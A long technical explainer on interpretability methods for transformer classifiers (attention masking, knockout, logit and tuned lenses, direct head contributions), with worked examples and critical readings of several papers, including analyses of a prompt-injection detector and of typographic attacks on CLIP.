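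One layer earlier, patches → CLS can matter, but only if the last layer's CLS → patches then carries the change to CLS. A separate mask for each region would show whether it does. The cost would have been small, since each partial masking took Li and colleagues about 0.6 seconds. The last layer also provides a free test of the code: if masking a patch row there changes a logit, the masking code has a bug. (Models that average the patch tokens instead of using CLS are an exception.)

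The direction of the arrows also affects how Li and colleagues interpret a head in layer 2. In this head, every patch attends to the patch below it, except those in the bottom row, which attend to CLS. A token receives information from the tokens it attends to, so information moves up the image and the bottom row receives content from CLS. Li and colleagues instead take the pattern to show information passing row by row down to CLS. The bottom row may attend to CLS simply because it has no patches below it.

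### Masking before and after the softmax

One way to switch off a link is to set its weight to zero after the softmax, as Li and colleagues did. The other is to set its score to minus infinity before the softmax. Both give the link zero weight, but with the second method the softmax distributes the full weight of 1 among the remaining tokens.

Suppose the CLS row of a last-layer head covers three tokens: CLS itself, an ear and a dog lead. Their weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. At full weight, they would add 1, 4 and −2 to the cat-minus-dog margin. The head's direct contribution is

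0.2 · 1 + 0.5 · 4 + 0.3 · (−2) = 1.6

Masking the ear after the softmax leaves 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. Masking it before the softmax rescales the other two weights from 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6, which gives 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8. The results for all three tokens are:

| Token masked | Contribution, masked after the softmax | Contribution, masked before the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| CLS | 1.4 | 1.75 |
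| Ear | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Dog lead | 2.2 | 3.14 |

For CLS, the two methods even give effects of opposite sign. Masking CLS after the softmax lowers the margin, which suggests that CLS supports "cat", but masking it before the softmax raises the margin, which suggests that it works against "cat".

The two methods give different results because masking before the softmax shifts the masked tokens' weight to the other tokens. Let w be the total weight on the masked tokens, m their average effect on the margin and r the average effect of the other tokens, with both averages weighted by attention. The intact contribution is w·m + (1 − w)·r. Masking after the softmax lowers it by w·m, which is what the masked tokens add. Masking before the softmax lowers it by w·(m − r), which is how much more they add than the other tokens would with the same weight. CLS has an effect of 1 and the other two tokens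 average 1.75, so masking CLS before the softmax increases the head's contribution towards "cat".

Papers don't always distinguish adding minus infinity before the softmax from zeroing the attention weights after it. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes adding minus infinity as equivalent to zeroing the attention weights and values. This is true for the masked tokens, but adding minus infinity also increases the weights of the remaining tokens. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) states that the remaining weights are "automatically renormalized".

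Masking attention weights after the softmax and then rescaling the row gives the same result as masking the scores before the softmax. Lin and colleagues masked partially, multiplying the patch weights by 0.1 and then rescaling. Subtracting the natural logarithm of 10 (about 2.3) from the patch scores before the softmax would have produced the same matrix.

Like removing whole heads, both methods can put the model in unfamiliar states. Masking after the softmax leaves a row that adds up to less than 1, so the head's output is often too small. Masking before the softmax can give the remaining tokens far too much weight. For example, if a head gives CLS → CLS a weight of 0.05, masking CLS → patches before the softmax raises that weight to 1, a twentyfold increase. An entire row can't be masked before the softmax, because no token would be left to receive the weight.

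Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, removed image patches from the whole model by giving them large negative attention scores in every layer. Ordinary models may respond badly to such inputs, so Covert and colleagues fine-tuned a copy to match the original's predictions while random patches were missing. The copy handles masks better, but its heads may no longer work as the original's did, which is a drawback when the goal is to explain the original's heads. Kim and colleagues changed no weights and substituted average representations for the image tokens.

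Masking after the softmax seems the better default for a head-by-class map. In the last layer, it removes exactly the masked region's direct contribution, and the regions' contributions add up to the head's, apart from changes in the final normalisation. Masking before the softmax is better for measuring what the head would contribute if it could not attend to the masked tokens.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used both a row mask and a controlled shift of weight to study typographic attacks on CLIP, in which a misleading word added to a picture makes the model classify the word instead of the object. Hufe and colleagues ranked heads by the share of their CLS → patches attention that fell on patches with text. They then went down the list, zeroing each head's output for CLS but not for the patches. They kept each change that improved accuracy on attacked images, and stopped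 before accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point. This affected at most about a tenth of the heads and raised accuracy by up to 22 points on a version of ImageNet-100 with misleading text.

One experiment tested how these heads work by setting the CLS → CLS weight to a chosen value α and rescaling the patch weights to add up to 1 − α. As α rose, the predictions moved from the written word towards the object. This is good evidence that the attack works through the CLS → patches region of these heads, because the experiment changes only how weight is divided between the two regions.

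The ranking is open to the usual objection to attention weights, stated in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), that a head can attend strongly to a patch with text and still pass on something other than the text. The accuracy test in *Dyslexify* guards against including many such heads, but a head that transmits text despite a low rank could go unnoticed.

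### Blocking links over a span of layers

Masking a link in one layer may have little effect if the receiving token can get the same information in the next. Researchers therefore often block a link in several consecutive layers and in all their heads at once. This is called attention knockout, and it usually works before the softmax:

score(i, j) ← −∞ for every blocked pair (i, j), in every head of the chosen layers

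Here token i receives information and token j supplies it. Moving the span up and down the network shows where information passes from j to i.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) applied a variant of this method in *Label Words are Anchors* to language models that classify text from examples in the prompt. The prompt contains one labelled example per class, such as a film review followed by "Positive", and ends with the text to classify. Wang and colleagues proposed that information from each example accumulates at its label word in the early layers, and that the model uses this information at the last position in the deep layers to predict the class.

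To test the first half of this claim, they set the attention weights from each label word to all earlier tokens to zero, in either the first five or the last five layers. They tested GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, and the larger GPT-J on four tasks: sentiment, question type, news topic and emotion. They measured how often the predicted label stayed the same and how much the five most likely next words changed. Blocking this attention in the first five layers had a large effect, but there was almost no effect when they blocked it in the last five layers or blocked attention from random words instead of label words.

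The second measure was necessary because the predicted label can stay the same even when the model's output changes substantially. For one news article, "World" scored highest among the four permitted labels with and without the block. But the block changed the most likely words overall from "World", "Technology" and "Politics" to a list that included "The" and "Google", so the model had largely stopped predicting the kind of answer the prompt called for.

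The evidence for the second half is weaker because it is only a correlation. Wang and colleagues showed that the attention weights on the label words in the deep layers predict the model's answer with an AUC of about 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they didn't test what happens when the links from the last position to the label words are blocked.

In a compression experiment that comes closer to a causal test, Wang and colleagues discarded the examples and kept only the internal states of the label words and of formatting words such as "Review:". GPT-J still gave the same label as it had with the full examples in 89 per cent of cases, and GPT2-XL in 79 per cent. When random words replaced the label words, both models did so in about 49 per cent. The label words therefore hold much of what the model needs from the examples, but the experiment doesn't show in which layers the last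 position retrieves it.

One can also define the blocked region by class. In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) studied vision-language models that pass image patches through a language model, and used linear classifiers to assign each patch a class at every layer. They picked images in which the model confused two classes, such as a ceiling with some patches labelled "sky". They prevented all image tokens from attending to the patches of one class in every layer of the language model. When they blocked the "sky" patches, those patches changed to "ceiling" in earlier layers than usual. Blocking the correctly labelled "ceiling" patches made the correction worse. So patches seem to spread their class to others through attention, whether it is right or wrong, at least in images with this kind of confusion.

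Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, give detailed figures for Laya, a text classifier with 28 layers of 16 heads. Its input lists each possible answer as a marker token followed by a name and a description. Laya computes each answer's score from its marker, so it in effect has one class token per class. Khan and colleagues moved each name to the next answer's description, so that "technical", for example, might stand next to the description of a billing question. The correct answer is the one with the right description, but their fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name on 58.8 per cent of 951 questions.

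They then blocked different links in spans of four layers on a smaller sample of 320 questions. The first two columns of figures below cover the 160 questions from two topics that they had not used to select components. The last column covers all 320, with the names in their original places.

| Links blocked (layers counted from 0) | Follows the name (%) | Follows the description (%) | Correct with original names (%) |
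|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 23.1 | 90.3 |
| Marker → own name, layers 12–15 | 65.0 | 33.1 | 90.6 |
| Marker → own name, layers 14–17 | 19.4 | 77.5 | 90.0 |
| Marker → own name, layers 18–21 | 57.5 | 41.9 | 90.3 |
| Marker → own description, layers 14–17 | 90.6 | 3.8 | 88.4 |
| Marker → question, layers 14–17 | 75.0 | 23.1 | 90.9 |

On all 320 questions, blocking the name links in layers 14 to 17 cut the share of answers that followed the name from 66.9 to 16.2 per cent. The median margin between the answer with the right name and the answer with the right description fell from +12.2 to −22.4. Blocking links to the question, the text or the other answers changed the share by less than six points in any span. Accuracy with the original names hardly changed because the name and the description then point to the same answer, and either is enough.

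These blocks act before the softmax, so blocking the markers' links to their names increases their other attention weights. In the head most focused on names, 74.8 per cent of a marker's attention falls on its own name, and blocking that link would multiply the remaining weights by about four. Part of the shift towards the description may therefore come from a stronger description signal rather than the loss of the name. Blocking the question links doesn't rule this out, since it strengthens the name and the description equally. Repeating the experiment with masking after the softmax would separate the two effects.

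*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* cautions that a knockout can also damage a prediction without showing that the path normally carries the decisive information. Khan and colleagues therefore also tested whether they could restore the lost margin by copying the markers' states from a run with the original names into a run with swapped names. Copying the states after layer 12 restored at most 4 per cent of the margin, because the markers could still pick up the swapped names afterwards. Copying them after layer 16 restored 70 to 90 per cent. The location surprised the researchers, who had predicted in writing that the markers would pick up the names in the first third of the network.

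Removing whole heads gave very different results from the name block. Removing any one of the 448 heads changed the share of name-following answers by at most 8.8 points. Removing the 80 heads with the strongest effect lowered the share on the two held-back topics to 29.4 per cent, still higher than with the name block, and cut accuracy with the original names from 90.3 to 41.9 per cent. Those heads evidently carry much information besides names, and blocking only selected links preserves it.

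Attention weights gave some indication of which layers mattered, but not which heads. Across the spans of layers, average attention on names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking, although there were only 13 spans and they overlapped. Across individual heads, the correlation between attention on names and the effect of removal was 0.01. These results come from one architecture and from questions that a language model wrote, so the layer numbers in particular may not apply to other classifiers.

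## Measuring whether a head pushes towards or against a class

Masking a head shows how much the output changes without it, but requires a separate run for each head. A single run of the intact model provides the vectors to multiply to get every head's direct contribution to the difference between two classes' logits. The sign of that contribution shows which of the two classes the head pushes towards.

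### From a head's output to a signed score

With the final normalisation included, the direct contribution of a head that adds the vector a to CLS is

D = (w(cat) − w(dog)) · ( g ⊙ (a − ā) / σ )

Here ā is the mean of the entries of a, σ is the standard deviation of the entries of CLS's final state in the intact run, g is the normalisation's learned scale, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A positive D favours cat and a negative D favours dog. Leaving out σ doesn't change the sign of D, but it makes its size hard to compare between photographs, because the same head output counts half as much on a photograph where σ is twice as large.

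For the toy classifier, suppose that vectors have only three entries, that w(cat) = (2, 1, 0) and w(dog) = (0, 1, 1), and that there is no normalisation. The difference between the class vectors is then (2, 0, −1), and the four heads could have these outputs:

| Head | Output | Effect on cat logit | Effect on dog logit | Effect on margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (0.5, 1, 0.5) | +2.0 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
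| B1 | (0, 4, 0) | +4.0 | +4.0 | 0.0 |
| A2 | (1, 0, 0) | +2.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| B2 | (−0.4, 0, 0) | −0.8 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The separate logits show the effect on each class, which the margin alone does not. B1 has the longest output of the four, but it raises both logits equally. B2 favours dog by lowering the cat logit, without changing the dog logit.

Heads like B2 exist in real models. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) examined a language model on prompts that contained a false statement contradicting a fact the model had learned. Several heads strongly favoured the false answer and two strongly favoured the fact. These two attended to the false answer in the prompt and lowered its logit by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head did. They did little to raise the logit of the fact.

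Projecting a head's output onto more than two classes can also show which class the head pushes towards. In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), one head had a strongly negative contribution on prompts where the model failed to predict the letter A. Projecting its output onto every capital letter showed that it consistently favoured Q.

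For ViT-Base, projecting all 144 head outputs onto all 1,000 classes takes about 110 million multiplications per image, less than one per cent of the computation needed to run the model once.

However, D leaves out effects through later layers and covers only what the head adds to CLS. If a head writes a strong cat signal to the patches, that part of its output has a direct contribution of zero, even if a later head moves the signal to CLS, where it determines the prediction.

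### Reading classes from intermediate states

The same multiplication works on a token's whole state. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced this for language models in 2020 as the "logit lens", which applies the model's final output weights to the state after each layer. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, brought the idea to image classifiers. They applied the class vectors to CLS and to every patch, layer by layer, in seven vision transformers. For each token they computed

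identifiability = 1 − (number of classes with a higher logit than the correct one) / (number of classes)

A token scores 1 if the correct class has the highest logit. The average score rose with depth in all seven models, for patches as well as CLS, but it varied more among patches. In the last layer of ViT-B/32, which cuts images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the correct class had the highest logit in 60.73 per cent of patches. This happened in earlier layers for patches on the object than for background patches, and in a larger share of them by the last layer (71.91 against 56.24 per cent).

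Vilas and colleagues then blocked attention in ViT-B/32. When they set the weights from each patch to all other patches to zero, the share of patches whose top-ranked class was correct fell from 60.73 to 0.12 per cent, close to the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Patches evidently can't form a class signal in isolation, although such a severe block might also have damaged their states in other ways. Blocking attention from patches to CLS didn't change the share, which suggests that patches in this model don't need CLS to relay information between them to form a class signal.

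They also removed patches from the input. Without the background, the share of object patches that ranked the correct class first fell from 71.91 to 44.70 per cent. Without the object, 38.68 per cent of background patches still did so. The class vectors therefore seem to include information about typical surroundings, so a head that supports "zebra" may be passing on information about grassland.

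The percentages come from the last layer, where patch states can no longer affect the class score. It would have been better to measure at the second-to-last layer.

Vilas and colleagues compared attention and feedforward blocks by counting how often the correct class had a higher logit in a block's output than in its input. For attention blocks, this happened more often than chance in at least some layers, especially for the CLS token. For feedforward blocks, it happened more often than chance only near the second-to-last layer and less often elsewhere.

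This comparison is a poor measure of whether a block supports the class, because the block's output is added to its input. Suppose the input has a cat logit of 3 and the block adds 2. The logit rises to 5, but the measure counts this as a failure because 2 is less than 3. If the input has a logit of −3 and the block adds −1, the measure counts a success although the logit falls to −4. The low rates for early feedforward blocks therefore don't show that these blocks push against the correct class. Counting how often a block's direct contribution is positive would have avoided the problem.

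Vilas and colleagues also projected the blocks' output weights onto the class vectors and found closer matches in late feedforward blocks than in attention blocks. For example, the classes that best matched one row of feedforward weights in layer 11 of ViT-B/32 were racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball. Attention blocks promoted classes more weakly but in more tokens. Influence on the leading class peaked in layer 11 of 12 for feedforward blocks and in layer 12 for attention blocks. This order makes sense because layer 11 has the last feedforward block whose changes to the patches can still reach CLS.

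Vilas and colleagues also used the class vectors to make a map for each head. They projected CLS onto a chosen class after each layer and computed how the fit would change if CLS attended slightly more to a given patch. For a photograph of an impala that the model labelled "ibex", this gives one map for "impala" and one for "ibex". They tested these maps only after summing them over all heads and layers. Removing patches in order of importance gave slightly worse results than an established method from 2021, so the sum is a reasonable guide to important patches. The accuracy of any single head's map remains untested.

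Whether patches on an object have a higher average score for its class than background patches do depends heavily on the model. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) measured how often this happens. In ViT-B/16, the object's patches had the higher average score in 98.4 per cent of images. Of 25 classifiers, 19 showed this pattern on at least two thirds of images. But in DeiT-S/16, a vision transformer with a different training recipe, only 1.4 per cent of images did, and training ViT-B/16 with a different optimisation method reduced its share to 6.4 per cent. All 26 CLIP-style models had higher scores in the background for most images. The classifiers with higher background scores still classified accurately.

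Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a one-layer toy transformer's output class scores do not determine which pattern appears. The value matrix in their construction contains a factor α. Object patches have the higher class score on average if α is positive, and background patches do if α is −1 or lower. The class token receives the same evidence either way, because a negative α reverses a signal that was already reversed in the patches. In experiments with larger models on synthetic images, training runs on the same data sometimes produced different patterns.

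A patch with a negative cat score can therefore support "cat" if the heads that read it reverse the sign. This problem does not affect a head's direct contribution to CLS, because the classifier applies the class vectors to the sum of the contributions to CLS.

### Why the final layer's weights misread early layers

Early layers are hard to read even for the tokens from which the model makes its predictions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the logit lens can fail badly on language models. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the current input word. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some words over others. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias as the divergence between the average prediction at a layer and the average final prediction,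 and found about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. The same measure gave only 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of a small and a large model from the same family.

Part of the error is a missing constant, because applying the output weights early leaves out everything that later layers add. If those layers add about 3 to the cat-minus-dog margin on every photograph, an early state will look about 3 points too favourable to dog, whatever the photograph shows.

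The other part comes from changes in how the model represents information. A direction that encodes "cat" in layer 3 may differ from the one the classifier uses at the end, since later layers can translate one into the other. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of internal states differ more between layers that are further apart, and often change sharply at the last layer.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

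logits = W · normalise( A h + b )

Here h is the state after the layer, W holds the final output weights, the matrix A translates between the two representations, and b adds the missing constant. Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts only A and b, so that the resulting predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. Across the language models that Belrose and colleagues tested, these predictions were much better and much less biased than those of the logit lens.

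However, the correction is fitted to correlations, so A may use a cat signal in a state even if later layers don't use it, because the signal helps to predict the answer. Belrose and colleagues checked for this by removing from the model's own states the directions that most affected the tuned lens. Removing them also tended to have a large effect on the model's output. This is good evidence for the models they tested, but the check needs to be repeated for each new model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), makes the same general point that a model need not use the information that can be decoded from its internal states.

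The tuned lens also works better in some models and layers than in others. *LatentLens* (2026) trained it on the image tokens of four vision-language models and counted how many tokens it made interpretable. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one model and did worse in the other three. In one of those three, it helped in early layers but fell by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31.

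For a single head, how serious the error is depends on what the projection is used for. If the model normalises the running sum only once, at the end, D is a correct term of the final margin for a head in any layer, because the head's output stays in that sum. But D can be a poor estimate of the head's influence, because an early head's output serves mainly as input to later layers, and the small part of it along w(cat) − w(dog) may be incidental.

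Later layers can also erase that part. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found heads in a four-layer language model that consistently remove what earlier heads wrote. If a head writes +2 to the margin and a later head removes it, their direct contributions are +2 and −2. The two heads appear to push strongly in opposite directions, although their direct contributions sum to zero.

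One could include the learned matrix A in the head's score, giving (w(cat) − w(dog)) · A a, again ignoring normalisation. This estimates how later layers usually transform such an output. The score is then no longer a term of the actual margin, and it can't replace masking, because A describes the average input and later layers may treat a particular photograph differently.

The error can also distort comparisons between models. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on blurred images and applied its classifier to the CLS token after every layer. On new blurred images, accuracy rose from 64.9 to as much as 75.3 per cent, and the correct class ranked first from an earlier layer. The model may recognise blurred objects earlier, but fine-tuning could also have brought the middle layers closer to the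 representations the classifier was trained on, which would produce the same result. Fitting a tuned lens to both models would help distinguish these explanations.

### An influence score for a prompt-injection detector

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) scored heads using direct contributions and applied the score to a classifier that detects prompt injections, inputs that try to make a language model ignore its instructions. The classifier is based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, and has 12 layers and two classes, INJECTION and BENIGN. They tested it on about 30,000 prompts, roughly two thirds of them benign.

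Their score for head h in layer k is a product of three numbers:

S = Δ · C · α

Δ is the head's output projected onto w(INJECTION) − w(BENIGN), so its sign gives the direction. C is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and α is the layer's share of what all attention layers add to the running sum. To compute the shares, they measure how close a component z is to the total r,

proximity = max( ‖r‖₁ − ‖z − r‖₁ , 0 )

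and divide by the sum over all components. The notation ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the total is (3, 1), a component (2, 0) has a proximity of 4 − 2 = 2, and a component (−1, 0) has a proximity of 0 because it is further from the total than a vector of zeros would be.

The product is meant to count a head as influential only if it has a direction and also makes up a substantial part of what the network computes. But Δ already grows with the length of the head's output, so the product counts size more than once. The weighting can also hide opposition, because a head whose output points away from the rest of its layer gets a share of 0, and so a score of 0, however strongly it pushes against the predicted class.

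The scores also no longer add up to the margin, and their total can have the wrong sign. For example, three heads with direct contributions of +3, −2 and −2 sum to −1, which favours BENIGN. If their shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the weighted total is 1.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 = +1.0, which favours INJECTION.

Bouger and colleagues added up the scores layer by layer, separately for correct detections, correct benign classifications, false alarms and missed injections. Through most of the network, the INJECTION and BENIGN signals both grew gradually and largely offset each other. The last layers changed this balance, most visibly in the errors, where the INJECTION signal jumped in false alarms and the BENIGN signal rose in missed injections. They conclude that correct predictions come from a stable balance of opposing signals, and errors from a late imbalance.

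Some imbalance is unavoidable, because a false alarm is by definition an input whose final margin favours INJECTION. More notably, the signals were more extreme in errors than in correct predictions, and the change came in the late layers. That timing is uncertain because the final weights fit the last layers best, so an imbalance that arose earlier in another representation might become visible only there. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest a learned projection for each layer. DeBERTa complicates the analysis further because it normalises the running total after every block, while Belrose and colleagues note that both lenses mainly suit models that normalise before each block.

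A few late heads had the largest scores, especially head 6 of the last layer (layer 11, counting from 0). Its average positive score was the highest in all four groups: 0.03 for correct detections, 0.06 for correct benign classifications, 0.13 for false alarms and 0.07 for missed injections. But it also had the most negative average for correct benign classifications (−0.04) and missed injections (−0.06). The positive and negative averages apparently cover different inputs within each group. Without knowing how many inputs each average covers, one can't tell which class the head pushes towards overall.

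The total scores of correctly classified benign prompts formed three clusters. The median prompt length was 2,103 characters in one cluster and 313 and 115 in the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that the model uses several internal processes to classify prompts as benign. The same heads could also be responding more or less strongly depending on prompt length. Removing the leading heads separately for each cluster would test this.

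They did test removing heads from the model as a whole. For each of the two correct groups, they ranked the heads by three criteria: the combined score, the projection Δ alone, and the share alone. They then removed the top six under each. The table reports F1, which combines the share of injections caught with the share of alarms that were justified. The intact model's F1 was about 0.912.

| Heads chosen for | Criterion | Change in correct injection detections | Change in correct benign classifications | F1 after removal |
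|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Combined score | −257 | +50 | 0.898 |
| Injection | Projection only | −161 | +32 | 0.904 |
| Injection | Share only | −117 | +8 | 0.905 |
| Benign | Combined score | −138 | −9 | 0.903 |
| Benign | Projection only | −273 | +47 | 0.897 |
| Benign | Share only | −130 | −8 | 0.904 |

The results for the injection heads fit the claim. Removing the heads identified by the combined score did the most damage, specifically to injection detection. The model also classified 50 more benign prompts correctly, which suggests that some of these heads interfere with recognising benign prompts.

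The benign heads don't fit it. Removing the six selected by the combined score reduced correct injection detections by 138, but correct benign classifications by only 9 out of more than 20,000. The test therefore gives no evidence that these heads were specific to the benign class. Removing the heads selected by the projection alone also did more damage than removing those selected by the combined score, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that combining the criteria leads to the largest loss of performance.

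All six removals had much the same effect. The model caught fewer injections but classified benign prompts about as well as before. One reason may be that heads 2 and 6 of the last layer rank near the top for both groups. Another may be that removing almost any six late heads shifts this classifier towards BENIGN. Removing random sets of six heads from the same layers would test this, but the paper and its appendices report no such control. The paper also doesn't state what replaced the heads' outputs. If they were replaced with zeros, the shift could come from losing a constant offset.

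The margins of benign prompts may also have fallen without changing accuracy. Comparing the average change in margin for each class with the change for random heads would test the score much better. So far, the experiment shows that the selected heads matter somewhat for detecting injections, but it gives little reason to prefer the combined score to the plain projection.

### Heads that change sign with the input

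A head can favour a class on some inputs and oppose it on others according to a simple rule. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found such heads in a transformer they trained to solve Sudoku puzzles. In Sudoku, every row, column and three-by-three box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The model has 8 layers of 8 heads and solved 97.5 per cent of new puzzles completely. Its classes include the 729 possible placements, one for each digit in each of the 81 cells.

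Many heads in the middle layers attended mainly to one part of the grid, such as a box or a group of three columns. Kniazev and Fijalkow projected the outputs of these heads onto the placements. For a head that attended to three columns, they compared puzzles with and without a given digit in one column. If the column already contained a 7, for example, the head lowered the logits for placing a 7 anywhere in it; otherwise, it raised them. Heads that attended to rows and boxes behaved the same way.

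The head's contribution to a fixed placement, such as a 7 in the top left cell, therefore has no constant sign. Its average over many puzzles could be close to zero, or could mostly reflect how often the test puzzles have a 7 in that column. Splitting the puzzles by whether that column contains a 7 recovers the rule. For an image classifier, one could similarly split the cat photographs by a property that might matter to the head, such as whether a dog is also visible. The right property is harder to find for images because they have no explicit rules to suggest it.

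Kniazev and Fijalkow checked three heads by masking. They replaced each head's output at the end of the clues with its mean over 1,280 other puzzles and measured the change in the logits of illegal placements (digits the region already contained). If a head suppresses such placements, masking it should raise their logits. As a control, they measured the same change in a region of the same type that the head did not specialise in.

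| Head | Region | Change in the head's own region | Change in the control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

This is stronger evidence than the removals in the injection detector, because the projection predicted which logits should rise and where, and the control region shows that masking these heads doesn't raise the logits of illegal placements across the whole grid. But the experiment tests only half of the rule, since it doesn't show whether masking a head lowers the logits of digits missing from its region, which the projection also predicts.

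The model's last feedforward block shows how much the sign of a contribution can depend on which class is used for comparison. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 units in it that respond when only one digit remains possible for a particular cell. Each unit raises the logits of all nine digits in that cell by nearly the same amount. It therefore adds almost nothing to the margin of a 7 over a 4 in the same cell, but a lot to the margin of that 7 over any digit in another cell. The correct digit usually had the highest logit in its cell before this block, so the units mainly determine which cell the model fills next.

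## Keeping one head and silencing the rest

Removing a single head shows how well the rest of the model performs without it. The opposite experiment keeps one head, silences all the others, and tests which classes can be identified from its output alone. Ido Kanter's group at Bar-Ilan University has developed a method based on this idea and applied it to small image classifiers and a small version of BERT. The group's main claim is that different heads specialize in different classes, although the training procedure does not assign classes to heads.

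### From frozen layers to a table of labels

Koresh, Gross and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi*, using a transformer with seven layers, which they call blocks, and four heads per block. A convolutional layer turns the image into 256 tokens, each a vector of 256 numbers, 64 for each head. The model pools the tokens into one vector with a learned weighted average instead of using a class token, and a linear classifier computes the logits from that vector. The researchers trained the model on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes (or labels), where it reached 80.9 per cent accuracy.

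The procedure has seven steps:

1. Keep the first m blocks of the trained model, freeze their weights and discard the rest.
2. Attach a new classifier with random weights to the output of block m, and train only this classifier on the same task.
3. Silence all the new classifier's inputs except one of the 256 entries of the pooled vector, which the papers call a node.
4. Run the validation images through the network and average the 100 logits over all images of each true label. The result is a table with 100 rows (true labels) and 100 columns (logits).
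5. Divide every cell by the largest one.
6. Mark the cells above a threshold, usually 0.3.
7. Reorder the labels so that the marked cells form square clusters along the diagonal. Marked cells outside the clusters count as noise.

In a cluster of size 3, images of any of the three labels strongly raise the logits of all three.

For a single node, the table has a very simple structure. The new classifier multiplies the node's value by one weight per label, so apart from constant terms each cell is

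T(i, j) = x(i) · w(j)

where x(i) is the node's average value on images of label i and w(j) is its weight towards label j. Suppose there are only four labels. The node averages 1.0 on cats, 0.8 on foxes, 0.4 on buses and −0.5 on ships, and its weights towards the same labels are 1.0, 0.9, −0.4 and −0.7. The table is then:

| True label | Cat logit | Fox logit | Bus logit | Ship logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
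| Cat | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.40 | −0.70 |
| Fox | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.32 | −0.56 |
| Bus | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.16 | −0.28 |
| Ship | −0.50 | −0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

At a threshold of 0.3, cats and foxes form a cluster of size 2. Ships form a cluster of size 1, because a negative value times a negative weight is positive. Photographs of buses raise the cat and fox logits by 0.40 and 0.36, and those two cells are noise.

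A head has 64 nodes, and its table is the sum of their tables. Each cell is therefore the dot product of the head's average output on label i and the new classifier's weights for label j. This is the formula for a direct contribution, but with the new classifier's weights instead of the model's own.

The method applies its threshold to raw logits. A head that raised all 100 logits equally on photographs of cats would therefore mark a whole row of cells without changing any prediction, and nearly all of those marks would be noise.

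### Signal and noise in the CIFAR-100 model

To summarise the tables, Koresh and colleagues count how often each label appears in a cluster and compare this with two kinds of noise. Let K be the average number of clusters per table, C their average size, N the number of tables, L the number of labels and n the average number of noise cells per table. Then

signal = K · C · N / L

internal noise = signal · (C − 1) / (L − 1)

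external noise = n · N / L²

ratio = signal / (internal noise + external noise)

The signal is the number of nodes in which an average label belongs to a cluster. Internal noise is how often one particular other label shares that cluster. External noise is the number of nodes in which an average cell is marked without belonging to a cluster.

After block 7, a node's table has 4.9 clusters of average size 2.9, and the clusters cover 14.6 diagonal cells. The researchers counted these cells directly, so the figure differs slightly from 14.2, the product of the two averages. The signal is 14.6 · 256 / 100 = 37.4. Internal noise is 0.73. With 417.2 noise cells per table, external noise is 417.2 · 256 / 10,000 ≈ 10.7 (the paper gives 10.6). The signal-to-noise ratio is 3.28. This means that about 37 of the 256 nodes strongly raise the cat logit on photographs of cats, and about 11 strongly raise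 the logit of any given wrong class.

The same calculation for every block gives:

| Block | Accuracy of the new classifier | Diagonal cells in clusters | Noise cells | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.464 | 9.3 | 517.5 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 9.5 | 475.4 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 9.1 | 411.9 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 7.8 | 346.9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 0.767 | 6.9 | 318.5 | 2.12 |
| 6 | 0.797 | 6.8 | 299.5 | 2.25 |
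| 7 | 0.811 | 14.6 | 417.2 | 3.28 |

The ratio, whose overall rise Koresh and colleagues take to be the basis of the model's success, follows accuracy only loosely. Between blocks 2 and 5, accuracy climbs by 19 percentage points while the ratio goes from 1.94 to 2.12. In block 7, the ratio rises by nearly half, but accuracy gains only 1.4 points.

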